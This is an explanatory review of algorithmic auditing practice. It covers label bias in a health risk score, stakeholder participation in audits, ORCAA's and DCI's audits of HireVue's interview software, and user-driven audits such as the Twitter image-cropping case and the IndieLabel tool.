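The result of an audit depends on which outcome the auditor measures. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the software predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. But when Obermeyer and colleagues measured health instead, they found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

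Across the whole sample, Black patients had an average of 1.90 active illnesses and white patients 1.20, a difference of almost 60%, but Black patients' care cost only 12% more. They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits than white patients. Because they had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients, so they ranked lower in a forecast of spending.

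Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) points out that the programme has limited places, so a healthier patient who gets in can keep a sicker one out. If the auditor's terms had named cost as the correct target, the auditor would have had no reason to report any of this.

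Illness is not a perfect target either. The hospital wants to help the patients who will benefit most, and assumes that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Medical records also omit undiagnosed illnesses, which may be more common among people with poor access to doctors. The programme's purpose is partly a question of values, which patients are as entitled to answer as statisticians. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by using a hospital's data and a better choice of target. Their study is strong evidence for leaving the objective open, though it offers little evidence on whether patients should join the audit.

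### A matrix for a hiring tool's assumptions

Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury designed a matrix to bring a hiring tool's objective into the audit. It has seven entries for each tool: its name, the stage of hiring at which it works, its goal, its data, how it functions, the assumption that makes it seem useful, and the intellectual history of that assumption. The auditor can take the name and stage from sales material. For the next four entries, the auditor must interview developers and hiring managers and inspect the data and models. The last requires archival research. Job seekers and their advocates can fill in some of the matrix from what vendors publish.

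The three authors completed it from public information for four tools that screen applicants. This is a shortened version:

| Tool | What it judges | Data | Assumption | Origin of the assumption, according to the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiretual | Experience | CVs, professional and social media profiles | A profile shows who fits the job | Social network theory: your connections reveal who you are |
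| Codility | Skill | Coding exercises | Test results predict skill at work | Vocational aptitude testing |
| pymetrics | Ability | Game scores of applicants and workers | Play predicts success at work | Eugenics: ability is innate and tests reveal it |
| Humantic | Personality | CV, LinkedIn and Twitter | Personality predicts fit | Personality types that stay stable over time |

The assumptions are useful because an auditor can test some of them. If personality is stable, a tool that measures it should give the same person the same result whether the CV is a PDF or a Word file, and an outsider can check this by submitting both. An auditor can reject other claims without comparing groups. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury argue that software which infers trustworthiness from facial expressions has no sound scientific basis, so it would not be a reasonable way to choose staff even if men and women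 passed at equal rates.

The column on origins is less convincing. A method's disreputable history is a reason to examine it more closely, but it doesn't show that the method fails. pymetrics could reply that it fits each model to a client's own high performers and needs no theory of innate ability. Evidence is needed to show whether the games predict performance, but the auditors of pymetrics left that question out of their scope. The matrix would have made that omission visible. Its designers call it a proposal and say researchers have yet to evaluate whether using it reduces harm.

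### Finding, paying and preparing participants

Audit teams often find participants through people they already know. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2023), Deng, Shen and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies who had asked users to help look for harmful behaviour in AI products. All 12 had trouble recruiting the people they wanted, and six relied heavily on personal networks or previous users. One American team needed people from Japan and Korea to judge the labels its software might give the sea between the two countries, whose name is disputed. The company had few Asian employees, and the team struggled to find suitable participants.

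Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, studied 18 "participation brokers", who recruit participants for machine-learning projects and turn their contributions into something developers can use. These brokers also often worked through an established organisation that participants trusted. This speeds recruitment and gives participants some collective strength, but it misses people who belong to no organisation. Brokers also found it harder to involve people affected by a system than people who operate it. One who worked on medical software said patients were nowhere near taking part in development. In hiring, this means a recruiter is much easier to find than a rejected applicant, although the employer has every applicant's address.

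All 12 practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study paid participants. Payment was simple for labelling 50 sentences but difficult when people explored or discussed a product. One team wanted to reward good feedback but gave up because it could not define "good". Another used stars and a leader board. Paying for time avoids having to define good feedback and gives participants no reason to report more faults than they find. The people best able to recognise a harm have often suffered it, so looking for it can distress them. Deng and colleagues urge audit designers to reduce that burden.

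Participants also need to understand the system, but training can lead them to overlook the same things the developers overlook. Eight practitioners wanted better ways to guide participants, while six worried that guidance would bias them. Asking "is this output biased against women?" draws attention away from bias against other groups. One team had more success when it explained why it had designed its recommendations as it did. Participants then began to ask whether they wanted such recommendations at all.

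Some brokers started with a working demonstration, since many people could not picture what a model would do. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that starting this way may close off the option of not using machine learning. An auditor could reduce the risk by asking applicants, before showing them the software, how they think an employer should choose staff.

### Who can speak for a group

Who may speak for a group depends on what they are asked to do in the audit. A blind applicant needs nobody's permission to show that an online test doesn't work with a screen reader. But a union or an elected panel has a better claim than an individual to agree that a certain gap between men and women is acceptable, because the agreement will affect other people. Even then, a union of shop workers represents people who already have jobs, and their interests may differ from those of applicants.

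An audit team that relies on counting opinions may miss an insult that only one participant recognises. One practitioner in Deng and colleagues' study pointed out that in ordinary labelling work, a team discards the person who keeps disagreeing with everyone else, but in an audit that person may be the one who recognises the insult. A team also can't easily imagine a group's perspective. Another practitioner's team had used invented user profiles and concluded that white employees could not understand Black artists' views through them.

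### From consultation to a veto

People who take part in an audit may have a great deal of influence or almost none. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described a "ladder of citizen participation", which *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) summarises as a scale of how far political and economic processes redistribute power to citizens. Applied to the retailer's audit, such a scale might look like this:

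| Influence | What applicants and their union can do |
|---|---|
| Informed | Learn that an audit is under way and, later, what it found |
| Consulted | Describe their experience, which the auditor may use or ignore |
| Working jointly | Help choose the tests and interpret the results |
| Sharing decisions | Vote on the scope and conclusions |
| Holding a veto | Stop the retailer using the software until they agree |

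A higher place on the scale is not always better. A panel with a veto could block a tool that most applicants prefer to the old procedure, and three people with a veto may represent the public less well than 500 people who answer a questionnaire. The scope of the vote or veto also matters. A union that can veto the software may be unable to make the retailer publish the audit.

### The charge of sham participation

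Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the misuse of participation "participation-washing" and describe three kinds of participation. In participation as work, people improve a system without consent, credit or pay, as web users do when they classify photographs to prove they are human. In participation as consultation, experts hold short workshops and may then ignore the input. Some cities require such workshops before approving building plans, and developers can treat them as a formality. Participation as justice means a lasting partnership that benefits both sides.

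An audit can easily fall into either of the first two. For example, twenty rejected applicants might spend an evening finding faults, after which the vendor sells a better product and advertises its work with the community. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) therefore advises asking who primarily benefits. Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI and raised concerns about industry projects that use algorithms as stand-ins for participants. Cooper and Zafiroglu cite this review among several that found limited evidence of equitable partnerships.

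One reply is that even modest consultation can change a product. A practitioner in Deng and colleagues' study was building software to predict who would donate to an institution. By talking to donors from minority backgrounds, the team learned that its data favoured rich white people, and it reframed the problem. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, however, Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) interviewed an internal auditor at a social media company who had seen many workshops and sticky notes lead to a couple of product changes, but never to a change in the model or its data.

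Some practitioners doubt that everyone affected should take part. One of Cooper and Zafiroglu's brokers said that innovation is not a consensus-building process, and another asked whether someone who only consumes a product needs to be included. These doubts carry some weight for a music recommender, but much less for software that decides who gets an interview, since applicants never chose it. Many applicants may still prefer an hour of paid consultation to a year on a committee. Sloane and colleagues accept short-term consultation if organisers design it for the particular setting, but they say justice appears impossible to achieve in commercial machine learning.

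*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) collects 131 participatory AI projects, all with documents showing that participants could influence decisions. Communities led 39 of the projects, and only six were public consultations. These counts don't contradict the critics, because the selection rule excludes most sham participation. The collection shows that participants can have substantial influence, but not how common this is. Only six of the 131 projects were participatory audits.

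Mushkani's minimum record for such a project covers the stage at which people took part, who they were, which decisions they could influence and how their views entered those decisions. If the retailer cannot fill in the last two items before the first meeting, it should tell applicants that it is only collecting their opinions.

### Who takes part in practice

Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations who carried out or studied AI audits, and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had worked on an audit. About 77% of these auditors checked accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, while 51% checked whether people had a working way to report harm. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about participation, 19 (41%) said involving those most at risk was critical, but only two (4%) linked to a method that showed evidence of doing so.

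That difference probably exaggerates the gap between belief and practice, since some auditors had signed confidentiality agreements and could not share examples. The survey also focused on professional auditors and did not systematically include community-led work, where participation may be greatest. Even so, only two of 46 could point to a documented example, which leaves other auditors very little to learn from.

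In government, officials as well as citizens can be missing from work on AI systems. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing and organising human communications for AI fairness assessment*, interviewed 11 practitioners who worked on Dutch public-sector systems, mainly for detecting fraud and assessing risk. Citizens were structurally absent from every stage of these systems' life, and policymakers and subject specialists were less involved than developers. Policymakers and the people who used the systems often lacked the technical skill to interpret the output. Developers therefore ended up deciding what was fair and advising on policy, though they might not have the skills to do so. Bringing citizens and developers together would not fix this without the officials responsible for the policy.

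Davis and colleagues' review is newer and broader, though their search ended in late 2024. Developers had a significant role in 46.6% of the 58 documents, subject experts in 44.8%, end users in 39.7%, outside vendors in 25.9% and managers in 10.3%. In hiring or welfare, the end user is the recruiter or caseworker. The review has no separate category for people whom a system judges, so the end-user figure doesn't show how often they were involved. About two-thirds of the documents propose or outline an audit method rather than apply an existing one, so the percentages partly describe what researchers think should happen.

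The interviews and the survey rely on professionals' accounts. Participants might describe the same workshops differently, particularly on whether anyone used their input.

### Access, secrecy and the last word

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also asked auditors what they needed but did not get. A contract could have covered most of what the auditors named.

| What the auditor lacked | Auditors, out of 43 |
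|---|---|
| A commitment to fix problems within a set time | 28 |
| Reports of harm made after release | 18 |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 17 |
| Freedom to publish a report | 16 |
| Technical inputs to the system | 15 |
| Access to people who have dealt with the system | 15 |
| Access to people who built or deployed it | 10 |

Access depends heavily on who employs the auditor. No internal auditor reported lacking the necessary data or technical details, but 58% of hired outsiders and 50% of independent auditors did. The comparison between hired and independent auditors is uncertain because the groups were small (16 and 11 people) and independents may choose questions they can answer from outside. A contract therefore needs to list the data, software versions and staff that the auditor may consult. It should also say whether the auditor can contact applicants directly, since an employer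 that selects the interviewees can leave out the angriest applicants.

Some companies prefer not to know what an audit would find. Several people Costanza-Chock and colleagues interviewed said that lawyers discouraged audits because a company that knows about discrimination is easier to hold liable. Auditors' two highest-ranked obstacles were reluctance to be audited and cost. Even a willing company may worry about publicity, as six of the 12 practitioners in Deng and colleagues' study did. One said that a report from users would be extremely useful if it went only to the company.

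A general confidentiality clause protects applicants' private records and the vendor's code, which the vendor has some right to keep from competitors, but it also covers the audit's findings. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) draws on auditing in other fields, where companies have compromised auditors by selecting or paying them and have hidden results behind nondisclosure agreements. Such a clause is especially awkward for an advocate, such as a union representative who learns that the software rejects older applicants but can't help them because she has promised not to tell anyone.

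An access agreement can protect private data and trade secrets without giving the company control of the conclusions, as the agreements for both pymetrics studies did. The company can remove confidential details from a draft, correct factual errors in writing and publish a reply. If it can rewrite the text or delay publication indefinitely, it has a veto, even if the contract doesn't call it one. Deng and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from software security, where researchers report a flaw privately and publish it if the company misses a deadline. The same arrangement could cover participants, who would otherwise have to choose between trusting the company and going to the press.

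The contract should also control how the company describes the audit. HireVue drew criticism for misrepresenting its audit's results while keeping the full report behind a nondisclosure agreement. pymetrics published its audit in full, but some researchers still objected in an open letter because the company had marketed it as a "third-party audit" even though it had paid for the study and its employees had co-written it.

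An auditor hired by the customer may also need the vendor's permission. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, where outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. Barcelona Activa had the same problem with TalentClue. The retailer will have the most bargaining power before it buys the CV software, so the purchase contract is the best place to secure an auditor's access to the scores, the rejected applications and the vendor's own test results.

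## Interviewing stakeholders and ranking their concerns: the HireVue audit

In April and May 2020, the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) audited one use of HireVue's interview software, mainly by asking people how it could fail them. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded ORCAA in 2016, the year she published *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about harmful scoring systems. HireVue had more than 700 customers when the results came out. Kahn (2021) reported in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* that only about 20% of them let the software score candidates. At the rest, people watched the recorded interviews.

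### The use case and the interviews

ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's pre-built assessments for people early in their careers, including students recruited on campus. A candidate answers set questions in front of a webcam and plays psychometric games. The software scores eight competencies, such as communication, adaptability and cognitive ability, and the scores determine the candidate's rank. The employer invites the highest-ranked candidates to an in-person interview, rejects the lowest-ranked and has someone review the rest.

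HireVue also built custom assessments, which predict an outcome that the customer chooses, such as sales or performance reviews, but ORCAA did not examine them. ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" use case because it had learned more from complex examples than from easy ones.

The audit had four steps:

1. ORCAA and HireVue defined the use case, and ORCAA read the company's documents.
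2. ORCAA interviewed the stakeholders, asking each how the system could fail and what that would mean for them.
3. ORCAA put the stakeholders and their concerns into a grid, the ethical matrix, and discussed with HireVue which concerns were most pressing.
4. ORCAA met HireVue's specialists, and each priority concern got a list of tasks for the company.

The auditors interviewed HireVue's data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff. Outside the company, they interviewed one customer, one AI fairness researcher and three organisations that spoke for candidates. Integrate Advisors represented neuro-atypical people, such as those with autism, while Jopwell and re:work represented minority candidates.

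ORCAA's list includes no individual candidates, but The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* reports that Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said job candidates were among those interviewed. At least one of the three organisations, Integrate Advisors, had worked with HireVue before the audit, checking its interview questions for wording that neuro-atypical candidates might misunderstand. That work gave it useful knowledge of the product, but an organisation that already works with a vendor may be slower to condemn it.

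### The ethical matrix

The matrix comes from food ethics. Ben Mepham, a bioscientist at Nottingham University, recalls in *Ethical priorities for future agrifood research* that he first outlined it in a chapter of the book *Food Ethics*, which Tansey (2019) dates to 1996. Each row is an interest group, which may be farm animals or the environment as well as people, and the three columns are wellbeing, autonomy and justice, according to the Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix* (2019). For a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, the cell for cows and wellbeing covers whether the hormone makes them ill, and the cell for consumers and autonomy covers whether people can tell which milk to avoid.

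Mepham adapted the columns from the four principles that Beauchamp and Childress had proposed for medical ethics. He kept autonomy and justice, and put wellbeing in place of the duties to do good and to avoid harm.

O'Neil kept Mepham's rows but, as she explains in *Algorithmic Stakeholders*, used the concerns that stakeholders raise as columns. A group whose members have different concerns gets several rows. In hiring, for example, older candidates and disabled candidates would each have their own. Her columns are more specific than Mepham's, but they depend on whom the auditor invites, because a concern that nobody raises has no column. Mepham's fixed columns prompt questions about every group's autonomy, even if nobody has mentioned it.

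ORCAA did not print the HireVue matrix in its report. A small one based on the concerns it describes might look like this, with invented entries:

| | Scores differ between groups | Software can't score an answer | Candidate drops out | Candidate doesn't know what the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HireVue | Dealbreaker: lawsuits, lost sales | Less useful product | Skewed data | Complaints |
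| Customer | Dealbreaker: legal liability | More work for recruiters | Fewer good applicants | Less informative scores |
| Minority candidates | Dealbreaker: fewer interviews | Different treatment | No chance of the job | Less chance to prepare |
| Neuro-atypical candidates | Nobody has the data to check | Speech disorder counts against them | Dealbreaker: no other way to apply | Misread questions |

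For each cell, O'Neil asks how important the concern is to that group, how likely things are to go wrong and how bad that would be. She accepts that the answers are subjective and that different participants would lead the conversation differently.

ORCAA and HireVue then asked which concerns, if they came true, would threaten the whole system or be a "dealbreaker" for some stakeholder. This question protects small groups better than averaging everyone's ratings does. Suppose four parties rate two concerns from 0 to 10. All four give the first concern a 4, while one party gives the second a 9 and the other three give it a 1. The averages are 4 and 3, so the first concern ranks higher, although the second might keep one group out of work altogether. Asking about dealbreakers puts the second concern on the list. This works less well when every party has a dealbreaker, because someone must still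 choose among them.

Schroeder and Palmer, in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, found a similar weakness in Mepham's version, which they consider helpful for finding facts but much less helpful for weighing the ethical problems it uncovers. In this audit, ORCAA and the vendor weighed the problems. ORCAA does not describe the customer or the candidates' organisations as taking part in that discussion, so they were consulted but did not share the decision. DataIQ's *Assess biased algorithms with an ethical matrix* quotes O'Neil as saying that the matrix "shows you who is in power". HireVue had a row in this audit's matrix and also helped to rank the concerns.

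### The adverse-impact test

Stakeholders told ORCAA that systematic score gaps between groups would be a major risk. HireVue already tested its models for adverse impact by sex, age, race and ethnicity. It also dropped inputs that were closely correlated with race, sex or age but added little to the prediction.

In ORCAA's example of the test, 75% of men and 70% of women pass. The impact ratio is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93, which is above 0.8. HireVue treats such a result as reassuring only if each group has at least 50 people and there are at least 400 overall.

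If the ratio is slightly below 0.8, HireVue considers two other measures of the gap. One is the odds ratio, which should be between 0.7 and 1.4. In the example, the odds of passing are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 for women and 0.75/0.25 = 3 for men, so the odds ratio is 0.78. The other is Cohen's h, which compares two percentages after a transformation that gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. Here it is 0.11, below the limit of 0.2.

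These extra measures make the test more lenient when few people pass. If 10.5% of men and 8% of women pass, the impact ratio is only 0.76, but the odds ratio is 0.74 and Cohen's h is 0.09. HireVue could class that result as inconclusive.

HireVue also tests for statistical significance at the 5% level. The gap in the example would be significant with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, but not with 200 of each. HireVue does not release an assessment if the gap is both large enough and significant. If the evidence is partial or inconclusive, it recommends that customers not use the assessment to disqualify anyone.

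Running the test requires knowing who belongs to which group. Employers often don't collect data on disability, religion or national origin, so HireVue could promise only exploratory work on those characteristics.

### Short answers

Stakeholders also worried that the format would disadvantage some people. For example, people less used to technology might struggle with the games, and people with speech disorders might find being on video disconcerting.

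HireVue's software checked whether each recorded answer contained enough speech to score. If an answer didn't, the software set the application aside for a human reviewer, a step HireVue called "thresholding". The company had introduced this step earlier because it feared that scoring such answers automatically could hurt some groups. Thresholding affected about 5% of videos.

The audit prompted HireVue to compare rates of referral to human reviewers across ethnic groups, and the rates differed. A main cause was very short answers, such as "I don't know", which minority candidates gave more often. HireVue confirmed that its training data contained enough short answers for the models to score them accurately, and then let the models do so. According to ORCAA, this closed the gap in referrals.

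Closing that gap may not have helped the candidates. Suppose 60 minority candidates and 30 white candidates give very short answers, and human reviewers used to advance a third of each group. If the software now ranks them all near the bottom, 20 minority candidates and 10 white candidates who would have advanced no longer do, even though both groups go through the same procedure. Reviewers may also have been harsher than the software. ORCAA's report gives no figures on what happened to these candidates afterwards, so it can't show whether the change made hiring fairer.

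HireVue was also considering asking a follow-up question, such as "Could you say more?", to give candidates another chance to answer. According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), the company still sends some answers to people because the answers are too short or unclear. It monitors how often this happens at each customer, but an overall rate would not show a new gap between ethnic groups.

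### Accents, opting out and facial analysis

When ORCAA wrote its report, HireVue had compared the scores of native and non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents, though it was working with a transcription company to learn how accents might affect scores. HireVue also changed its models to depend less on particular words, since saying "soda" instead of "pop" probably shouldn't affect a score.

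HireVue's 2025 statement gives transcription error rates of 7% to 10% for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, compared with 15% to 30% for rival services. The lower rates are a good reason to choose that supplier, but a gap between groups could remain. In a 150-word answer, that could mean about 10 wrong words for one group and 15 for another. The error rates don't measure the effect on applicants' scores.

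If one group of candidates abandons an assessment more often than others, a fairness test of only those who finish won't show it. HireVue found "suggestive evidence" in its past data that some groups were more likely to give up after starting. The data could not show who had left before starting, so the company planned a survey of job seekers. Zuloaga told Kahn that some groups may be less comfortable being interviewed by software, which could have skewed all of HireVue's data.

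The company also planned instructions encouraging candidates to discuss alternatives with the employer's diversity team before starting. By 2025, candidates could refuse AI scoring and have a recruiter rate the same interview.

Facial analysis attracted the most publicity, but HireVue had begun to remove it before the audit. In 2019 a HireVue executive said facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a competency score, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that year. HireVue stopped putting visual features into new models early in 2020 and removed them from older ones at their annual reviews. Chief executive Kevin Parker attributed the decision to negative coverage and an internal assessment that the benefit was too small. Zuloaga told Kahn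 that nonverbal data usually added about 0.25% to a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. These figures are compatible with the executive's, because a feature can change scores a lot without making them much more accurate.

Stakeholders still told ORCAA that facial analysis might make candidates uncomfortable. They also feared that the system would send candidates with head or face coverings to human review more often. ORCAA could not tell whether that would help or hurt those candidates.

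### What the interviews added

An auditor with HireVue's data but no interviews could have reached some of these findings:

| Finding or concern | Could data alone have revealed it? |
|---|---|
| Score gaps by race, sex or age | Yes, and HireVue already tested for them |
| More short answers from minority candidates | Yes, if the auditor compared unscored videos by ethnicity |
| Lower scores for some accents | Only if someone labelled the accents |
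| Some groups give up more often | Partly, because the data begin when a candidate starts |
| More human review for people with head coverings | Only if someone labelled the videos |
| Candidates don't know what the test measures | No |

The finding about short answers came from both interviews and data. Stakeholders worried in general terms about who could use the assessment, and the specific gap then showed up in HireVue's data. A routine test of scores would have missed it, because candidates who gave short answers had no automatic score. But a careful statistician might have looked at the missing scores anyway. The auditors of pymetrics, who did not interview applicants, found that some groups had more missing game data than others.

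The interviews were more useful for revealing candidates' confusion about the process. HireVue responded with a video showing how to play the games and clearer notice of whether an algorithm would evaluate them. It also gave students free practice assessments through college career centres and historically Black colleges. Statistical tests would probably not have suggested any of these changes.

These results support asking open questions about a specific use. They are weaker evidence for involving candidates' representatives, because ORCAA attributes most concerns to "stakeholders" in general, so a reader can't tell whether re:work or one of HireVue's own data scientists raised them.

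### Criticisms and replies

In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, the policy researcher Alex Engler calls the audit "highly limited". It covered a single assessment and left out the types of model most likely to be biased. Jake Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, defends the narrow scope in TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*. He says ORCAA wanted a use case it could explore exhaustively, and that if an audit feels too narrow, the remedy may be to audit other specific uses too. That is a good defence of the method, but the narrow scope means customers can learn little from the results about custom assessments, which may be trained on biased performance reviews.

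Engler also objects that ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data or evaluate its models directly. Frida Polli, who ran the rival company pymetrics, told TechTarget that HireVue had answered some questions and "nobody confirmed anything". Parker replied that HireVue does make its code available, but that the code matters less than how the company has considered the effects on each stakeholder. Zuloaga told The Markup that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access in any way.

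ORCAA did not check the repairs, though the software's results matter a great deal even if its code matters little. It lists 20 steps, of which HireVue had finished or begun six before the audit. HireVue reported that it had since completed four, with five more under way and five planned. ORCAA accepted these assurances and states that it had not verified them. The repair for short answers would have been easy to check by comparing referral rates in each ethnic group before and after the change.

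The publicity drew further complaints. ORCAA had written that "the assessments" it audited worked as advertised on fairness and bias. In January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised", which sounds like a verdict on all its products. HireVue went on to name the use case but called it "representative", although ORCAA had written that it was not necessarily common or representative of the company's business. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of a company that monitors AI for bias, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's thoughtful analysis into marketing undermined the whole field. Parker denied that HireVue had misrepresented the results, and the company pointed out that its announcement had specified the scenario.

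At first, readers had to sign a legal agreement to open the eight-page report. Zuloaga told TechTarget that the report was open to anyone interested, and that HireVue only wanted to stop people copying it or quoting it "haphazardly", though critics of an audit need to quote it. By April 2022, visitors could download the full report from HireVue's website, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). Appel told VentureBeat that such disputes partly reflect the lack of legal rules, and suggested that companies should have to disclose audits as listed companies disclose their accounts.

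### HireVue's later audits

In April 2021 HireVue (2021) published an audit by the organisational psychologist Richard Landers. He spent 18 hours on meetings and documents, and tried the assessments as a candidate would. He found no significant concerns about adverse impact in the company's own tables, but warned that his conclusions were only as accurate as the information he had received. He recommended a separate study of each customer's applicants.

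Landers reports no interviews with candidates or their advocates, but he raised a concern about people who can get online only by phone. HireVue had compared phones and desktop computers in a study of 270 people and reported only a small, insignificant advantage for phones. Landers also noticed that the human raters whose scores the video models copy agreed less than research on structured interviews would suggest. An expert can therefore find some problems of this kind without a panel of stakeholders. HireVue later announced that Landers had accepted a research fellowship with the company, so he will be a less independent judge of its products in future.

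A traditional audit firm also reviewed HireVue's procedures. It found that the company met the standards in two areas and exceeded them in eight, according to the 2025 statement.

For New York City's audit law, HireVue hired DCI Consulting Group, a human resources consultancy. DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024) is a technical audit of nearly the same use that ORCAA studied, jobs for interns and new graduates. The software puts applicants into a bottom, middle or top tier, and DCI calculated impact ratios at both boundaries:

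| Adaptability score | Ratio for avoiding the bottom tier | Ratio for reaching the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.03 | Reference group |
| White | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Black | 1.07 | 0.93 |
| Asian | Reference group | 0.79 |
| Two or more races | 0.82 | 0.77 |

DCI calculated the ratios separately for each employer's use of the tool and then averaged them, so some exceed 1. It also calculated ratios for groups defined by both race and sex. For communication, the ratios for reaching the top tier, compared with white women, were 0.70 for Asian men and 0.76 for Black men.

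These figures suggest a gap in ORCAA's 2020 audit. In the use case ORCAA described, the highest-ranked candidates went straight to an interview, so the upper boundary mattered as much as the lower one. HireVue's main test compared disqualified candidates with those who could proceed. The company also checked whether rankings favoured any group, but only when choosing between models that had already passed. The figures don't show that ORCAA was wrong in 2020, because they come from applicants assessed between 2022 and 2024, after HireVue had revised its models, and DCI's averages include no test of significance.

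DCI compared only sex, race and combinations of the two, so its audit can't reveal problems with disability, accents or unfinished assessments. Interpreting its results also requires some knowledge of the employer. The drug company Pfizer has posted the previous year's edition, DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue* (2023), with a note that Pfizer evaluates candidates by the lower boundary. A gap at the top tier would therefore matter less to Pfizer's applicants than to those in ORCAA's use case.

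## Finding harms with people who have no AI training

ORCAA interviewed candidates' representatives about how HireVue's software might fail candidates. Other auditors ask lay people, who have no AI training, to look for the faults themselves. Lay auditors may use the system, examine its results or work through a written description of it. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) gives the main reason for involving them, which is that experts test only the hypotheses that occur to them, while users see an algorithm's effects in places where auditors never go. The argument is plausible, but it depends on whether lay people find real faults that experts would miss and whether developers can act on their reports.

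### From an odd result to a test

Many early lay audits began by accident. Someone noticed an odd result, guessed at the cause, tried variations to test the guess and compared results with other people. In 2021 Shen, DeVos and their co-authors named this "everyday algorithm auditing". In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), Li, Kingsley and colleagues studied 17,984 tweets about four such audits.

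More than 11,000 of those tweets concerned Twitter's image cropping. Users soon settled on a common test. They made a picture with Barack Obama's face at one end and Senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, with enough blank space between them that the preview could show only one, then swapped the faces and posted it again. The preview showed McConnell both times, so position could not explain the choice. The cause could still have been something other than skin colour, such as a difference in lighting, background or expression between the two photographs, and users needed to test many pairs of faces to rule that out.

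When many people run small tests, some will get striking results by chance. Suppose the software had chosen between faces by tossing a coin, and 1,000 users had each tried five different pairs of one white and one Black person. About 31 of them (1,000 × 1/32) would have seen the white face win every time, and they would have had the most reason to post their results. Anyone who saw only those posts would have concluded that the software was biased. In two of the four cases, somebody later checked the users' reports systematically.

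| System | What users noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's image cropping | Previews favoured lighter-skinned faces | Twitter's researchers measured unequal treatment by race and sex, and the company dropped automatic cropping |
| Apple Card | Wives received lower credit limits than their husbands | New York's regulator found no illegal discrimination |
| ImageNet Roulette, an art project that labelled people's photographs | Racist and sexist labels | About 600,000 images came out of the ImageNet dataset |
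| Portrait AI, an app that redraws photographs as old paintings | It made people of colour look white | The app's description now carries an apology, but by 2023 users were still reporting the fault |

Li and colleagues sorted the tweets by whether they proposed an explanation, supplied evidence, added context, spread the word or expressed anger. Most people tweeted only once. Li and colleagues conclude that spreading the word and expressing anger seem especially important for getting a response from a company or regulator. People who have no time to run tests may therefore still be able to help, but the response may depend on who complains. The Apple Card case involved prominent people, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the musician John Legend, and the regulator announced an investigation within days. Portrait AI's users attracted little press coverage and got no fix.

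*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how individuals search for harms. It found that people's own experience of bias strongly guided where they looked. This could explain how lay people find faults that experts miss. It also implies that an audit may miss faults that affect a particular group if nobody from that group takes part.

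Software companies have long offered bounties to people who report security flaws. In 2021 Twitter held the industry's first bounty contest for algorithmic bias. It published the code it used to crop photographs and invited entrants at the DEF CON hacker conference to show what harm the code could do. Twitter's researchers acknowledged afterwards that a professional audit cannot foresee every problem. But entrants had to work with code, so the contest suited programmers better than most of the people whose photographs Twitter had cropped.

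### Tools that guide the search

Lam and colleagues built a tool called IndieLabel for people who don't write code. They tried it on Perspective API, a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as the *New York Times* have used these scores to pick out comments for a moderator to review. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how an audit works:

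1. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the dividing line.
2. In about 30 seconds, the software trains a model to predict how that person would rate a much larger set of comments.
3. The auditor picks a topic from a menu or defines one with a list of words.
4. A chart shows where Perspective's scores on that topic agree with the predicted ratings and where they differ.
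5. The auditor reads examples, selects some to report and explains what is wrong with them.

An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. The predictions rely on collaborative filtering, a method also used to recommend films. Suppose two earlier raters scored most of the 20 comments as the auditor did, and gave a new comment 1 and 2 out of 5. The model would predict that the auditor would give it about 1.5. If Perspective's score is equivalent to a 4, the chart shows that Perspective rates the comment too harshly by the auditor's standard. This lets one person examine a pattern across thousands of comments instead of complaining about a single one.

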